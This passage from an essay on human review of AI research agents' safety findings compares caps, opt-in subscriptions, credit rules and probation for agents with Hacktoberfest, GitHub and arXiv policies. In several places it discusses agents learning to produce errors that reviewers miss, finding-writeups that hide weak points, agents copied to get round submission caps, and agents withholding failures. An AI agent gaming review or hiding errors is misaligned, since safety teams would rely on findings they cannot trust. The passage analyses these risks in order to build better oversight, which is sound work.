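It is harder to tell whether the new rules improved anything. *Hactoberfest 2021 recap* (Quincy, 2021) reports 294,451 accepted pull requests in 2021, 23% fewer than the 384,275 in the first four categories of the table for 2020. But 114,944 of the 2020 pull requests had qualified by default. Without them, the number rose by 9%, from 269,331, even though fewer people took part in 2021. Both comparisons are weak, because the 2021 event ran under the new rule for the whole month and accepted contributions through GitLab as well as GitHub.

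Quincy also says that maintainers saw less spam and better contributions in 2021. The recap includes comments from satisfied maintainers but no count of spam. DigitalOcean's verdict is not independent, because the company had designed the rules and had a reputation to repair. Even if spam did fall, opt-in was not necessarily the cause, since the company kept it while also changing the guidance, the penalties and the emphasis on the shirt. The flood of 2020 also came during a pandemic and after a viral video, so the following year might have been quieter under any rules.

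Outside data are inconclusive. Veracode's *A Spooky Occurrence in the Open-Source Ecosystem* found that far more people contributed code each day in October 2020 than earlier in the year, and that the average change was smaller. But it studied only people who had contributed in October 2020, so that month would have stood out even without Hacktoberfest. It also did not measure how much time maintainers lost.

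### Subscribing to questions

For research agents, the equivalent of the "hacktoberfest" topic would be a list of questions on which a safety team agrees to review findings. The team might list "Does this training method reduce deception in our current chatbot?" and require the code, the raw results and two replications with each answer. A laboratory that controls its review queue can do what DigitalOcean could not and refuse findings on any other question, so the list itself would limit how much reviewers receive.

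The team in the running example can admit about 11 of the 200 findings that agents produce each week. If the 200 findings were spread evenly over 40 questions, subscribing to two questions would bring in 10 findings a week. The team could choose questions its reviewers know well, or questions it has to make a decision about soon. Reviews might also get shorter, because the reviewers would not have to learn a new subject each time.

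But a subscription does not limit how many answers arrive. Appwrite, a software company that sponsored the 2021 event, posted 280 tasks for participants and received 1,237 pull requests from 449 people, according to Quincy. Agents could respond even faster. If the people running them redirected all their computing to the two subscribed questions, the team would be back to 200 findings a week. The team would also need a numerical cap.

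The wording of the questions also matters, because agents can easily make a finding appear to fit. Open-source projects mark some tasks as "good first issues" for newcomers. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI-generated contributions may meet the formal criteria, for instance by citing such a task and including code, but still be poor. An agent could likewise present almost any result as evidence about deception. Writing questions precise enough to prevent this takes time. Gornicki's eight days of preparation would come to about 64 hours, slightly more than the example team's weekly reviewing capacity.

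The most serious objection to opt-in is that teams can't subscribe to questions they haven't thought of. Suppose an agent working on something else discovers that a widely used test for deception fails whenever the model gives a long answer. This could matter more than any question the team subscribed to, but under a strict subscription no reviewer would see it. Teams may also avoid questions whose answers could delay their own projects. Hacktoberfest contributors raised a version of this problem in 2020, complaining that opt-in shut out small projects whose maintainers didn't know about the event, as well as neglected ones that most needed help. They also predicted that participants would pester maintainers for labels.

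The "hacktoberfest-accepted" label offers a partial answer, since it let a maintainer credit one contribution without opting the whole project in. A reviewer could likewise accept a single finding outside the team's subscriptions. The label worked because unsolicited pull requests still reached maintainers, who could notice a good one. A laboratory that blocks such findings would have to show reviewers at least a one-line description of each. The team could also keep a permanent subscription to evidence that something it already relies on is wrong.

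### Credit only for accepted findings

The other half of the 3 October rule gives credit only for accepted contributions, so a laboratory that adopts it has to decide what counts as credit. A T-shirt would not motivate an AI agent, so the credit has to reach whoever determines how many findings the agent submits, usually the people who run it. They may want recognition, promotion or a larger computing budget. If the laboratory trains its agents on the outcome of their research, the training reward can also serve as credit.

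The size of the reward affects how many submissions arrive. In a later year DigitalOcean replaced the free shirt with digital rewards, and Cowley reports that participation fell well below earlier levels, probably for that reason. A laboratory that rewards its teams less for each extra finding may therefore leave reviewers with less to check.

Giving credit only for accepted work deters poor submissions less when agents do the work than it did when people did. Let *R* be the value of the credit for an accepted finding, *P* the penalty for a rejected one, *c* the effort of submitting and *a* the chance of acceptance. Submitting is worthwhile when *aR* > (1 − *a*)*P* + *c*, or *a* > (*P* + *c*)/(*R* + *P*). A person who wanted a shirt had to spend time on every pull request, so *c* was noticeable. When an agent does the work, *c* is close to zero. Without a penalty, the operator gains by submitting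 any finding that has even a slight chance of acceptance.

Hacktoberfest's ban for repeated spam was one such penalty. The more careful the review, the smaller the penalty can be. In the earlier example, careful reviewers caught 16 of 20 wrong findings, so a wrong finding had a 20% chance of getting through. If submitting takes no money or effort, a penalty of more than a quarter of *R* is enough that anyone who knowingly submits a wrong finding loses on average. Hurried reviewers caught only 4 of the 20, so the penalty would have to exceed four times *R*. Penalties that large would also discourage honest operators from submitting surprising results they are unsure about.

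The fake projects show why the person who accepts a finding must be independent of the people who earn credit for it. Friends who approved each other's Hacktoberfest pull requests got a few shirts from DigitalOcean, but two laboratory teams that approved each other's findings could put an error into a safeguard. Reviewers' own rewards also matter. From 2021 maintainers could earn Hacktoberfest rewards too, and GitHub (2021) told them they could do so by accepting valid pull requests. A safety team that copied this would be rewarding its reviewers for approving findings. It should instead reward them for completing reviews, whatever the verdict.

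Reviewers also need to be able to accept work without approving it for use. The "hacktoberfest-accepted" label let maintainers credit good work that they had not merged, and they used it on more than 100,000 pull requests in 2020. A safety team could similarly credit a sound finding that a training method does not work, even though the team will never use the method. If only usable methods earned credit, agents and their operators would have a reason not to report failures.

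Even with these precautions, the rule rewards whatever persuades the reviewer. An operator can raise *a* by running another replication or by writing up the finding so that its weak points are harder to see, and the second may take less work. If acceptance feeds into an agent's training, the agent may learn, without anyone intending it, to produce errors that reviewers miss. The laboratory can reduce the incentive by holding back part of the credit and canceling it if a later replication fails. Hacktoberfest's 14-day waiting period did this on a small scale. That was long enough to correct a mistaken click, but an error in a research finding may take months to come to light.

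## Capping how much each source may have under review

A team that subscribes to a few questions still needs a numerical limit on what it receives. The simplest limits are on the number of submissions from each source. A cap on open work limits how many submissions a source may have awaiting review at once, and a rate cap limits how many it may make per week or month. In 2026 GitHub introduced a cap on open work for software projects, and arXiv, the largest preprint server, introduced a rate cap for everyone who submits papers.

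### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

Since 17 June 2026, maintainers have been able to limit how many pull requests a person without write access may have open in their project at once. If the limit is two, a contributor with two open pull requests must withdraw one or wait for a maintainer to merge or close one before sending a third.

GitHub's announcement lists two exceptions to the limit. Draft pull requests, which the sender has marked as unfinished, do not count, so the contributor can keep preparing the third change while the first two wait. Maintainers can also exempt people they trust by adding them to a bypass list, though those people still cannot change the code directly.

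A pull request from an AI agent counts toward the limit of the person using the agent, according to GitHub's later post on the feature. Someone who runs ten agents therefore gets no more slots than someone who writes all their code by hand. The limit stays until the maintainers change it, unlike the temporary interaction limits that projects could turn on during Hacktoberfest.

The same post quotes maintainers who like the feature. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing other software, says enthusiastic users had long sent many pull requests that needed almost identical review, and that AI made this worse. The limit lets the project keep accepting outside work at a level it can handle. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says the limit "helped us want to review pull requests again", because he knows nobody has just opened five or ten worthless ones. This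 matters in a volunteer project, where a maintainer who dreads the queue may not open it.

GitHub chose these testimonials to promote its own product, and they include no figures for the number of pull requests or for waiting times before and after the change. Tindle says only that he expects the limit to help with the backlog. The testimonials are reasonable evidence that some maintainers wanted a cap, but weak evidence of how it affects the quality of contributions or reviews.

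### arXiv's limit on new submissions

Since 1 October 2026, each person may make at most two new submissions to arXiv per calendar month and have at most three active at once, whatever their field. Boboris (2026) announced the change on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. People used to face a practical limit on how fast they could write papers, and moderators restrained the few who went well above it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. Boboris calls the new rule a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

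arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. arXiv relies on about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, so the latest figure comes to roughly 135 papers per moderator per month. The moderators check that a paper meets minimum standards, which takes much less time than peer review. But September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

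Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). He says this can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Moderators could already limit such authors at their own discretion. The new rule saves them from deciding whom to limit, but it also applies to productive authors whose papers are good.

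The Insider, a Russian news outlet, describes how arXiv counts submissions. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who submits it. A rejected paper counts because moderators have spent time on it, but one that the author deletes before publication does not. A paper still on hold from an earlier month does not reduce the new month's allowance. The limit of three active papers dates from 2024, before the monthly limit. A separate rule limits new versions of an existing paper to one a week after the fifth version.

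An author who submits two papers on 3 October cannot submit another until 1 November, even if both appear the next day. If moderators still have both on hold then, the author can submit a third paper but presumably not a fourth, which would make four active. The monthly limit therefore usually applies first, and the limit on active papers matters only when moderation runs weeks behind.

The rule does not limit total submissions, so about 20,200 people sending two papers each could match September's record. How far submissions fall will depend on how many came from people who sent more than two a month, and on whether those people find others to submit for them.

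Some scientists object to the principle. Avasthi (2026) complains that human bandwidth now determines how much science enters the record, rather than how much science people are doing. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a researcher can get from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. Cutts is more sympathetic to the cap, reasoning that publishing more papers is not the same as making progress, but thinks it looks like a last resort. Cutts reports that several journals and conferences have adopted similar limits. The Center for Open Science went further in August 2025 and stopped taking submissions to its general preprint server.

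Avasthi's objection is stronger against arXiv than it would be against a safety team's review queue. arXiv controls publication, so a paper above the limit does not appear there that month. A laboratory can limit what enters review and still let colleagues read everything else. The number of findings it can rely on would still depend on reviewers' hours, which are just as scarce without a cap.

### What happens when reviewing slows down or speeds up

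In the running example, a safety team can review 12 findings a week. If it wants findings to take an average of one week from admission to decision, Little's law gives a maximum of 12 open findings, so each of six agent teams gets two slots. At any moment, six findings are with a reviewer and six are waiting. Each waits about half a week and then takes half a week to review.

This arrangement uses the reviewers' time better than the earlier one, where random arrivals limited admissions to about 11 findings a week for the same average wait. With a cap on open work, a team can send a new finding as soon as reviewers decide on an old one. The six teams each produce about 33 findings a week, so they will nearly always have one ready. However, most findings now wait with the teams that produced them, and the one-week figure does not include that time.

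A rate cap of two findings per team per week would also admit 12 a week. The two caps give different results once reviewing speeds up or slows down. The figures in the table are for teams that always use their full allowance.

| What happens to reviewing | Reviews possible per week | Cap on open work: average time to a decision | Rate cap: backlog added in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 12 | 1 week | None, if review times never vary |
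| Two of the six reviewers are away | 8 | 1.5 weeks | 24 findings |
| Each review takes 10 hours instead of 5 | 6 | 2 weeks | 36 findings |
| Each review takes 2.5 hours instead of 5 | 24 | Half a week | None, but half the reviewers' hours go unused |

When two reviewers are away, the cap on open work lowers admissions to 8 findings a week without anyone having to change the cap, while the rate cap keeps admitting 12 findings a week, however many are already waiting. The first row also makes the rate cap look better than it would be in practice. Review times vary, so the safety team would have to set the rate cap below its reviewing capacity, for example at eight findings per agent team per month, or about 11 a week.

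A monthly limit that resets on a fixed date, as arXiv's does, creates another problem. If all six teams each sent their eight findings on the first of the month, reviewers would receive 48 at once and take four weeks to reach the last. A weekly limit, or one that counts findings from the previous 30 days, would spread the work more evenly.

Senders can plan around a rate cap more easily than a cap on work under review. An arXiv author who has used up October's allowance knows that the next one starts on 1 November. A GitHub contributor at the limit doesn't know when they can submit again, because that depends on a maintainer who may be busy or may have abandoned the project. In a laboratory, a finding that takes 32 hours to check would occupy a reviewer with 10 hours a week for more than three weeks, leaving its team with only one other slot in the meantime. Teams would therefore have a reason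 to send findings that are quick to check, even when slower ones matter more.

The more serious weakness of a cap on open work is that it lets teams submit more whenever reviewers speed up, even if the reviews are careless. Suppose the six reviewers are pressed to free up slots and spend one hour on each finding instead of five. They then review 60 findings a week, the teams fill every slot as it opens, and the average time to a decision falls to a fifth of a week. Anyone who looked only at the queue would think the process had greatly improved. Under a rate cap, the hurried reviewers would have nothing to do for most of the week, which might alert someone to the problem.

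The team could therefore use both, with two slots per agent team and an overall ceiling of 12 admissions a week. If better tools do cut the time a proper review takes, the team can raise the ceiling once it has checked that reviewers still catch errors. arXiv's rule combines the two as well, although its monthly limit is the main constraint.

The team also has to decide when a slot becomes free. On GitHub, a closed pull request frees its slot at once, so a contributor whose bad work is rejected within a day can send more the next day. With two slots, that allows 14 worthless submissions a week. arXiv avoids this by counting rejected papers. A safety team could similarly keep a slot occupied for a week after a rejection, which would limit a sender of such work to two submissions every eight days. The delay would also make teams more reluctant to submit uncertain results, so reviewers should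 apply it only to careless work, not to every finding that turns out to be wrong.

### How senders adapt

GitHub argues that a contributor with only a few slots must choose which changes most deserve review, and that this makes good work easier for maintainers to find. In the running example, each team would submit about one finding in seventeen. If the team knows which findings are sound and important, reviewers benefit a lot because the team has already sorted the work for them.

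Under a cap, teams may submit the findings with the most impressive numbers, which are especially likely to be flukes. Suppose a team tests seventeen training methods that have no effect, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best-looking method will appear to help by about 1.8 points. A cap could therefore leave reviewers with fewer findings but a larger share of wrong ones. A team should retest its chosen finding on fresh data before submitting it, and tell the reviewers how many candidates it chose from.

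Senders can also put more into each submission. arXiv's moderators have seen the opposite, called salami slicing, where authors divide one study into several thin papers. A cap discourages this because each paper uses part of the allowance. Combining results also helps reviewers up to a point, since they have to learn the experimental set-up only once. Combining results becomes a problem when a team packs unrelated claims into one submission to save slots.

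Suppose every team bundles five findings into each submission, and each bundle takes 25 hours to review. Under a rate cap of two submissions per team per week, reviewers would receive 300 hours of work a week but have only 60 hours to do it, so their backlog would grow by four weeks' work every week. If the cap instead limited each team to two open submissions, 300 hours of work would be waiting or under review at any time. Decisions would take five weeks instead of one, but the backlog would stop growing.

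A cap on open work also makes bundling less attractive, because a larger submission occupies its slot for longer. If a single finding waits half a week and takes another half a week to review, a slot produces one reviewed result a week. A bundle of five that waits half a week and takes 2.5 weeks to review produces five results in three weeks, or about 1.7 a week. Under the rate cap, the same bundle would give its team five times as many reviewed results as a single finding, if the reviewers kept up.

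Naito cites evidence from patents that people adapt to such limits. In 2008 the European Patent Office introduced fees for applications with many claims, the numbered statements of what the patent would protect. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the protection just as broad. Descriptions of inventions have also grown longer for two decades at offices that charged by the claim but, in effect, not by length. Language models make such adjustments easier, since anyone can ask one to compress a document without reducing its scope.

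One remedy is to limit reviewer hours instead of submissions. Each of the six teams would get 10 hours' worth of open work, enough for two ordinary findings but not for a 25-hour bundle. Somebody has to estimate the hours in advance. Naito's score, mentioned earlier, provides an estimate based on countable features, which for a research finding might be the number of claims, experiments and pages. The computer divides each count by the typical value for past submissions, replaces any result below one with one, and multiplies the results. Each feature can also have a weight, applied as an exponent.

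With equal weights of one, a finding with twice the usual number of claims, experiments and pages scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A finding with ten times the usual number of claims but a fifth of the usual experiments and pages scores 10, because having fewer experiments and pages than usual doesn't lower the score. Naito multiplies because the features may interact. A patent examiner, for example, compares every claim with every earlier document the application cites. The score measures only quantity, not difficulty, so a laboratory that records how long its reviews take should test whether the score predicts review times before relying on it.

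A simpler rule is to allow one claim per slot, along with whatever experiments support it. If a submission made five unrelated claims, reviewers could return it without reading the evidence. They would sometimes have to judge whether two claims belong together, but that would take only minutes.

### Choosing what the cap applies to

Senders can also get around a cap by spreading their submissions across several people. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large scientific collaborations to avoid arXiv's limit by having different co-authors submit their papers. A collaboration of 100 people could submit 200 papers a month this way without breaking any rule. Most such papers are probably legitimate, and counting each paper against every co-author's limit would penalize people who collaborate widely. But people could also lend their unused allowances to someone submitting worthless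 papers.

AI agents make it much easier to get around a cap on each submitter, because an operator can copy an agent in seconds. If a safety team allowed each agent two open findings, an operator who reached the limit could start another copy and get two more. Naito argues that a limit on submissions needs identity checks, because submitters will otherwise create extra accounts. Checking each agent's identity would not help, however. Each copy is a separate agent and can have its own name, so the cap has to apply to something harder to copy.

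The following table uses invented numbers for a laboratory with 600 agents, 30 people who run them, 15 research projects and six teams. As before, reviewers decide on 12 findings a week.

| What the cap applies to | Findings open at once | Average time to a decision | How a sender could get more slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent, two findings | 1,200 | 100 weeks | Copy the agent |
| Each responsible person, two findings | 60 | 5 weeks | Submit under a colleague's name |
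| Each research project, two findings | 30 | 2.5 weeks | Divide the project |
| Each team, two findings | 12 | 1 week | Divide the team |
| The whole laboratory, 12 findings | 12 | 1 week | Submit before others do |

A cap per responsible person is closest to GitHub's rule that an agent's pull requests count toward its user's limit. The number of people in a laboratory changes slowly, and reviewers know whom to ask when they don't understand something. In this example, though, the laboratory has 30 people and only 12 slots, so it would have to give the slots to teams and name a responsible person for each finding.

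Research projects are harder to copy than agents, since each normally needs a budget and approval. But they differ greatly in size, and a manager can relabel one project as two. In the experiment on automated researchers described earlier, each run ended with a single method, which limited the findings per run. Such a limit would protect reviewers only if the laboratory also limited the number of runs.

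A cap on the whole laboratory is the only one in the table that guarantees the one-week wait however people divide up their agents, projects or teams. Used alone, it would let a team with quick agents take all 12 slots. The laboratory could instead guarantee each of the six teams one slot and let them compete for the other six, with a maximum of three per team. No team could then shut out another, and a team with nothing ready would leave at most one slot unused.

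The total also has to cover every queue that the same reviewers serve. GitHub's limit applies to each project separately, so a person limited to two open pull requests per project can still have 600 open across 300 projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and says it is exploring controls that work across projects. A laboratory would have the same problem if it ran separate queues for, say, deception, cybersecurity and model training, but had the same six people review them all.

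GitHub's exemption for people with write access would also work badly inside a laboratory. It makes sense in open source, where maintainers worry mainly about strangers. In a laboratory, the people who run the agents are mostly trusted employees, so if they were exempt, the cap would limit almost nothing. A bypass list carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because one exempt researcher with a few hundred agents could submit more findings than everyone else combined. If the laboratory wants to let experienced researchers have more findings under review, it can give them a larger share of the 12 slots and still count their findings toward the total.

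## Restricting new contributors until they have a record

The caps described so far limit how much a source may submit, regardless of the quality of its earlier work. Open-source projects and arXiv also restrict people who have no accepted work yet, on the assumption that a newcomer's submission is more likely to waste a reviewer's time. A safety team could similarly check everything a new AI agent produces, then check less once the agent has a good record.

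### GitHub's interaction limits

GitHub (2017) introduced interaction limits to let heated discussions cool down. A maintainer could stop some people from commenting or sending pull requests for 24 hours. Maintainers can now choose 24 hours, three days, a week, a month or six months, according to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*. Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives the date of this change, so it is unclear whether GitHub made it in response to the Hacktoberfest flood of October 2020.

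People covered by a limit cannot comment, react with emojis, send pull requests, open issues (bug reports and requests), or edit comments and titles. The maintainer chooses one of three settings, which GitHub names after the people who may still take part.

| Person | "Existing users" | "Prior contributors" | "Repository collaborators" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened an account this morning | Shut out | Shut out | Shut out |
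| Has an old account but has contributed nothing to this project | Can take part | Shut out | Shut out |
| Has had one change merged | Can take part | Can take part | Shut out |
| Has write access | Can take part | Can take part | Can take part |

The mildest setting restricts only accounts less than 24 hours old, so someone who opened an account to win a T-shirt could start sending pull requests the next day. The middle setting requires a record, but a person counts as a prior contributor once a maintainer has merged their one-word correction.

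GitHub calls interaction limits "temporary cooldowns", and they suit temporary problems. A project worried about Hacktoberfest can block newcomers in October and readmit them in November, but a laboratory's agents will keep producing findings after a temporary limit ends.

By February 2026 GitHub had also let maintainers limit pull requests to collaborators or turn them off. Either setting prevents newcomers from earning a record by contributing code, so a project that still wants new people has to find them another way. Ghostty, for example, is moving to invitations and requires a discussion before it accepts any code. Vouch, a system Mitchell Hashimoto developed, lets people participate only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them.

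GitHub also plans to exempt contributors from pull request limits automatically, based on an earlier merged pull request in the project, the age of their account, or membership of an organization. A merged pull request shows that a maintainer once found the person's work acceptable. Membership shows that somebody knows who the person is, while an old account shows only that they signed up long ago. Account age and membership would be nearly useless for a laboratory's own agents, because every agent belongs to the organization and an agent's age is no evidence of the quality of its research.

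### Endorsement at arXiv

arXiv requires an endorsement before a person submits their first paper in a field. The endorser is an established author with enough recent arXiv papers in that field. Endorsers should know the person or see the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject, but they do not have to read it in detail or verify the results. Endorsement therefore says much more about whether the author belongs to the scientific community than about whether the paper is right.

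Until January 2026, first-time authors could usually skip endorsement if they had an email address from a university or research institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Science* that since 21 January they have needed an endorser even with such an address. People who have already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt. Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He said the rule was mostly meant to discourage unskilled beginners from sending in rubbish.

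According to its page *Math Endorsement*, arXiv now grants automatic endorsement in mathematics only to people who have an institutional email address and have claimed authorship of an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. An institutional address shows where somebody works or studies, but not that they have done research.

Endorsement moves some of the work from arXiv's moderators to established authors. In *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*, Monperrus reports receiving more requests because of generative AI, and now applies three checks to each, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile. A laboratory that made senior researchers vouch for every new agent would likewise take up some of the time it was trying to save. Vouching also helps only if people do it carefully. arXiv can suspend a person's ability to endorse, which gives endorsers some reason to refuse requests.

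arXiv's submissions still reached a record in September 2026, eight months after the stricter rule, though they might have grown even faster without it. Boboris says that repositories are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author, and a rule for first-time authors does not restrict an established author who starts sending five papers a month. The limit that arXiv introduced in October applies to new and established authors alike.

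Authors can also lose their standing. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for people whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as nonexistent references, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. If arXiv has declined an author's earlier work, it may also require that author to publish in conventional journals before submitting again.

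### What such limits put at risk

Restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, as GitHub acknowledges. Some of them would have become regular contributors and eventually maintainers who review other people's work, so a project that shuts them out may save review time now but have fewer reviewers later.

Ouf and Guizani provide some evidence of what a project could lose by restricting newcomers. They studied 2,001 newcomers who had joined open-source projects through events such as Hacktoberfest or Google Summer of Code, a three-month mentoring program. They matched each with a newcomer to the same project who had joined independently and made a similar number of commits, which are saved changes to the code. Across the 330 projects, 12.1% of the event newcomers became core contributors, compared with 9.6% of the others. The study defines core contributors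 as the smallest group that accounts for 80% of a project's commits. The event newcomers also stayed longer, for a median of 8.2 months compared with 4.8.

If these figures are right, a project that shuts out newcomers during an event turns away people who are at least as promising as those who arrive at other times. But the study included only people with at least three commits. Ouf and Guizani cite earlier research finding that about half of open-source contributors contribute only once, so the share of all newcomers who become core contributors is probably less than half the reported figure. The study also identified Hacktoberfest participants by the "hacktoberfest-accepted" label, which would have left out anyone who sent only spam. Only 516 of the 2,001 came from Hacktoberfest, while 909 came from mentoring programs, where a larger share became core contributors.

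The comparison between the two groups has weaknesses too. Ouf and Guizani excluded independent newcomers who were active during the events. Someone who stays with a project for a year is likely to be active in October or the summer, so if the exclusion covered a person's whole history, it would have removed many of those who stayed longest. Ouf and Guizani report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in core contributors, but a standard chi-squared test on groups of this size gives about 0.01, which still makes chance an unlikely explanation. They acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in experience or motivation, and they cite a study of Mozilla in which people who went through onboarding programs were half as likely to stay.

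The study also did not test a restriction. Maintainers cannot learn from it how many future core contributors a month-long limit would drive away, since some would wait and come back.

Rejection may also discourage people from contributing again. Legay, Decan and Mens (2018), in *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, studied three large projects, Ansible, Rails and Kubernetes. In Ansible, 85.6% of contributors sent another pull request after an acceptance, but only 73.0% did after a rejection. The other two projects showed the same pattern. People who left after a rejection may have been less committed to begin with, so rejection may not explain the whole difference.

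In the same study, maintainers accepted between 49% and 61% of people's first pull requests, depending on the project. For people who had sent at least 50, maintainers accepted between 74% and 81% of their first 50. Contributors presumably improved with practice, but those whose work was repeatedly rejected were also more likely to have left before reaching 50, and maintainers may have become more willing to accept work from people they knew. Legay and colleagues found acceptance rates for contributors with few pull requests too erratic to support any conclusion. GitHub's planned exemption after a single merged pull request would therefore rely on very little evidence about the contributor.

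A laboratory can be stricter with new AI agents than an open-source project should be with new people, because rejection does not discourage an agent and an agent that earns a good record does not become a human reviewer. The laboratory still has to train human reviewers, so a junior researcher who runs a new agent should get some feedback before the agent has a record.

### When an agent counts as new

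Unlike a person, an agent can keep its name while the laboratory replaces the model inside it. An agent's record applies to a particular combination of model, tools and kind of question, because the quality of its findings depends on all three.

A new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one, but different ones. Suppose the old model often left crashed runs out of its averages, and reviewers learned to check for this. The new model handles crashed runs correctly, but waits until it has seen the results to choose a baseline for comparison. The old model's record contains no evidence about this fault, and reviewers would still be looking for the previous one. The new model may also write more persuasively, which would make its errors harder to catch.

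A new plotting program hardly matters, but a new data-cleaning script could introduce the same mistake into every finding. The laboratory should decide in advance which tool changes reset the record, because a team with a deadline will be tempted to call any change minor.

arXiv offers a precedent for new kinds of question, since an author with dozens of papers in physics may still need an endorsement for a first paper in computer science. Similarly, an agent that has measured deception in chatbots reliably has not shown that it can predict how a model will behave after further training. The second task requires different experiments, and the reviewers may have no quick way to check the answer.

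A laboratory can also run many copies of one agent. If 30 copies each produce a sound finding, the laboratory has 30 observations of the same agent. A new copy can reasonably inherit that record if it uses the same model and tools for the same kind of question. But its agreement with the other copies adds little evidence that a finding is correct, because they may all share the same misunderstanding. If three independent researchers are each wrong on 10% of questions, all three will be wrong together on about one question in a thousand. Three copies with the same error rate and a shared misunderstanding could all be wrong on nearly one in ten.

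Shared mistakes also make a record less informative. By a standard formula, *n* findings whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 findings are worth about 4.4. An agent should therefore build its record on several datasets and experimental set-ups, and one copy should not vouch for another. Since 2021 GitHub has let maintainers stop people without explicit access from approving pull requests while still allowing them to comment. A safety team could likewise read agents' comments on a finding but count only human approvals.

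### A probation scheme

Suppose the safety team in the running example puts a new agent on probation. Reviewers check every finding until they have done 30 reviews in a row without catching a wrong one. They then check half of the agent's findings. After 30 more clean reviews they check a quarter, and after another 30 they check a tenth. The share never falls to zero. If reviewers catch a wrong finding, or the laboratory changes the model, the agent goes back to full review. The team picks the sample at random after the agent has submitted its findings, so that nobody can take more care over the ones that reviewers will see.

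Thirty clean reviews are better evidence of an agent's reliability when the reviewers are careful. If a share *w* of findings is wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones they check, the chance of 30 clean reviews is (1 − *wd*)³⁰. Careful reviewers in the running example catch 80% of errors. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time would then pass its first 30 reviews about 8% of the time, compared with about 62% for an agent that is wrong 2% of the time. With hurried reviewers, who catch 20% of errors, the worse agent would pass about 55% of the time. A team whose reviews have become nominal will therefore often give unreliable agents good records, and then check those agents less.

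The next table shows what each stage would achieve with 12 careful reviews a week. It assumes that 2% of the agent's findings are wrong and that colleagues may use any finding reviewers have not rejected, including those not selected for review.

| Share of findings reviewed | Findings released for use or rejected per week | Wrong findings that reach use per week |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.05 |
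| Half | 24 | 0.3 |
| A quarter | 48 | 0.8 |
| A tenth | 120 | 2.2 |

From the first stage to the last, the number of findings rises tenfold, but the number of wrong findings that get used rises about 46-fold, from roughly one every five months to more than two a week. The team could stop reducing review once it covers a quarter of findings, or keep reviewing every finding that would change a safeguard, however good the agent's record.

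Even this fairly reliable agent would often return to full review. Reviewers would catch a wrong finding about once every 62 reviews, or roughly every five weeks. Over a long period, if the model did not change, the agent would average about 45 findings a week rather than 120.

Changing models frequently would take up more of the reviewers' time. The first 30 reviews take all six reviewers two and a half weeks. If the agent works on four kinds of question and needs a separate record for each, the first stage takes at least ten weeks. A laboratory that replaced its model every 13 weeks would have little time to benefit from the lighter checking. It could shorten the first stage by testing each new model on questions that reviewers have already settled, including some that the previous model got wrong. The new model may have seen the answers in training, though, so a good score should not replace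 the first stage entirely.

Sampling also lets more errors through before anyone notices that an agent has become worse. If reviewers check a share *f* of findings and catch a share *d* of the errors in those they check, the agent will on average have submitted 1/(*fd*) wrong findings by the time they catch the first. With *d* = 0.8, that is 1.25 under full review and 12.5 when they check a tenth, whatever the agent's error rate. In the second case, an average of 11.5 wrong findings will already be in use.

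Returning the agent to full review leaves those earlier findings unchecked. At the last stage, the team releases 108 findings a week without review, or 432 in four weeks, and would need 36 weeks to review those 432. It should therefore record which findings it released unreviewed and who is using them, so that it can start with the ones that other work depends on.

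## Handling findings above the limit

In the running example, agents produce 200 findings a week and reviewers check 12, leaving 188 unchecked. Probation lets a safety team release some findings unreviewed once an agent has a good record, but many of the 188 will come from agents that don't yet have such a record. If the team has no rule for these findings, colleagues will probably start using them unchecked. Different kinds of finding suit different routes, and a team can use several at once.

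### Keeping findings for later

The team can put findings above the limit on a holding list and move one into the review queue whenever reviewers have time. This gives reviewers work in a quiet week and keeps findings that seem minor now but will matter in a month, when the laboratory considers using the method they concern.

Holding findings for later doesn't get more of them reviewed. If 200 arrive each week and the team admits 12, the average finding has a 6% chance of review however long it stays on the list. The list would grow by almost 9,800 findings a year without an expiry date, but would level off at about 750 if findings expired after four weeks.

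An expiry date works badly if reviewers take findings in order of arrival. They would always be working on findings about to expire, so everything they approved would be nearly four weeks old. Naito also notes that this order favors people who submit in bulk. Reviewers should be free to choose from the whole list.

A finding could sensibly expire on the day the laboratory replaces the model or safeguard it concerns. Anyone who still needs the finding could renew it by explaining why in a sentence. For patents, Naito proposes recording each application's legal date on arrival, so that applicants do not lose their priority during a long wait. A laboratory could likewise record who reported a finding first, which would give teams one less reason to push for early review.

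A laboratory can also refuse findings above the limit instead of holding them. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, apart from some empirical studies of AI in society. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators, encourage authors to distribute their work elsewhere and give SocArXiv time to write a policy. Findings refused by a laboratory would probably end up in a chat channel where nobody can tell which ones reviewers have checked. Refusal therefore makes more sense as a short emergency measure than as a permanent policy.

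### Sending findings back to the agents

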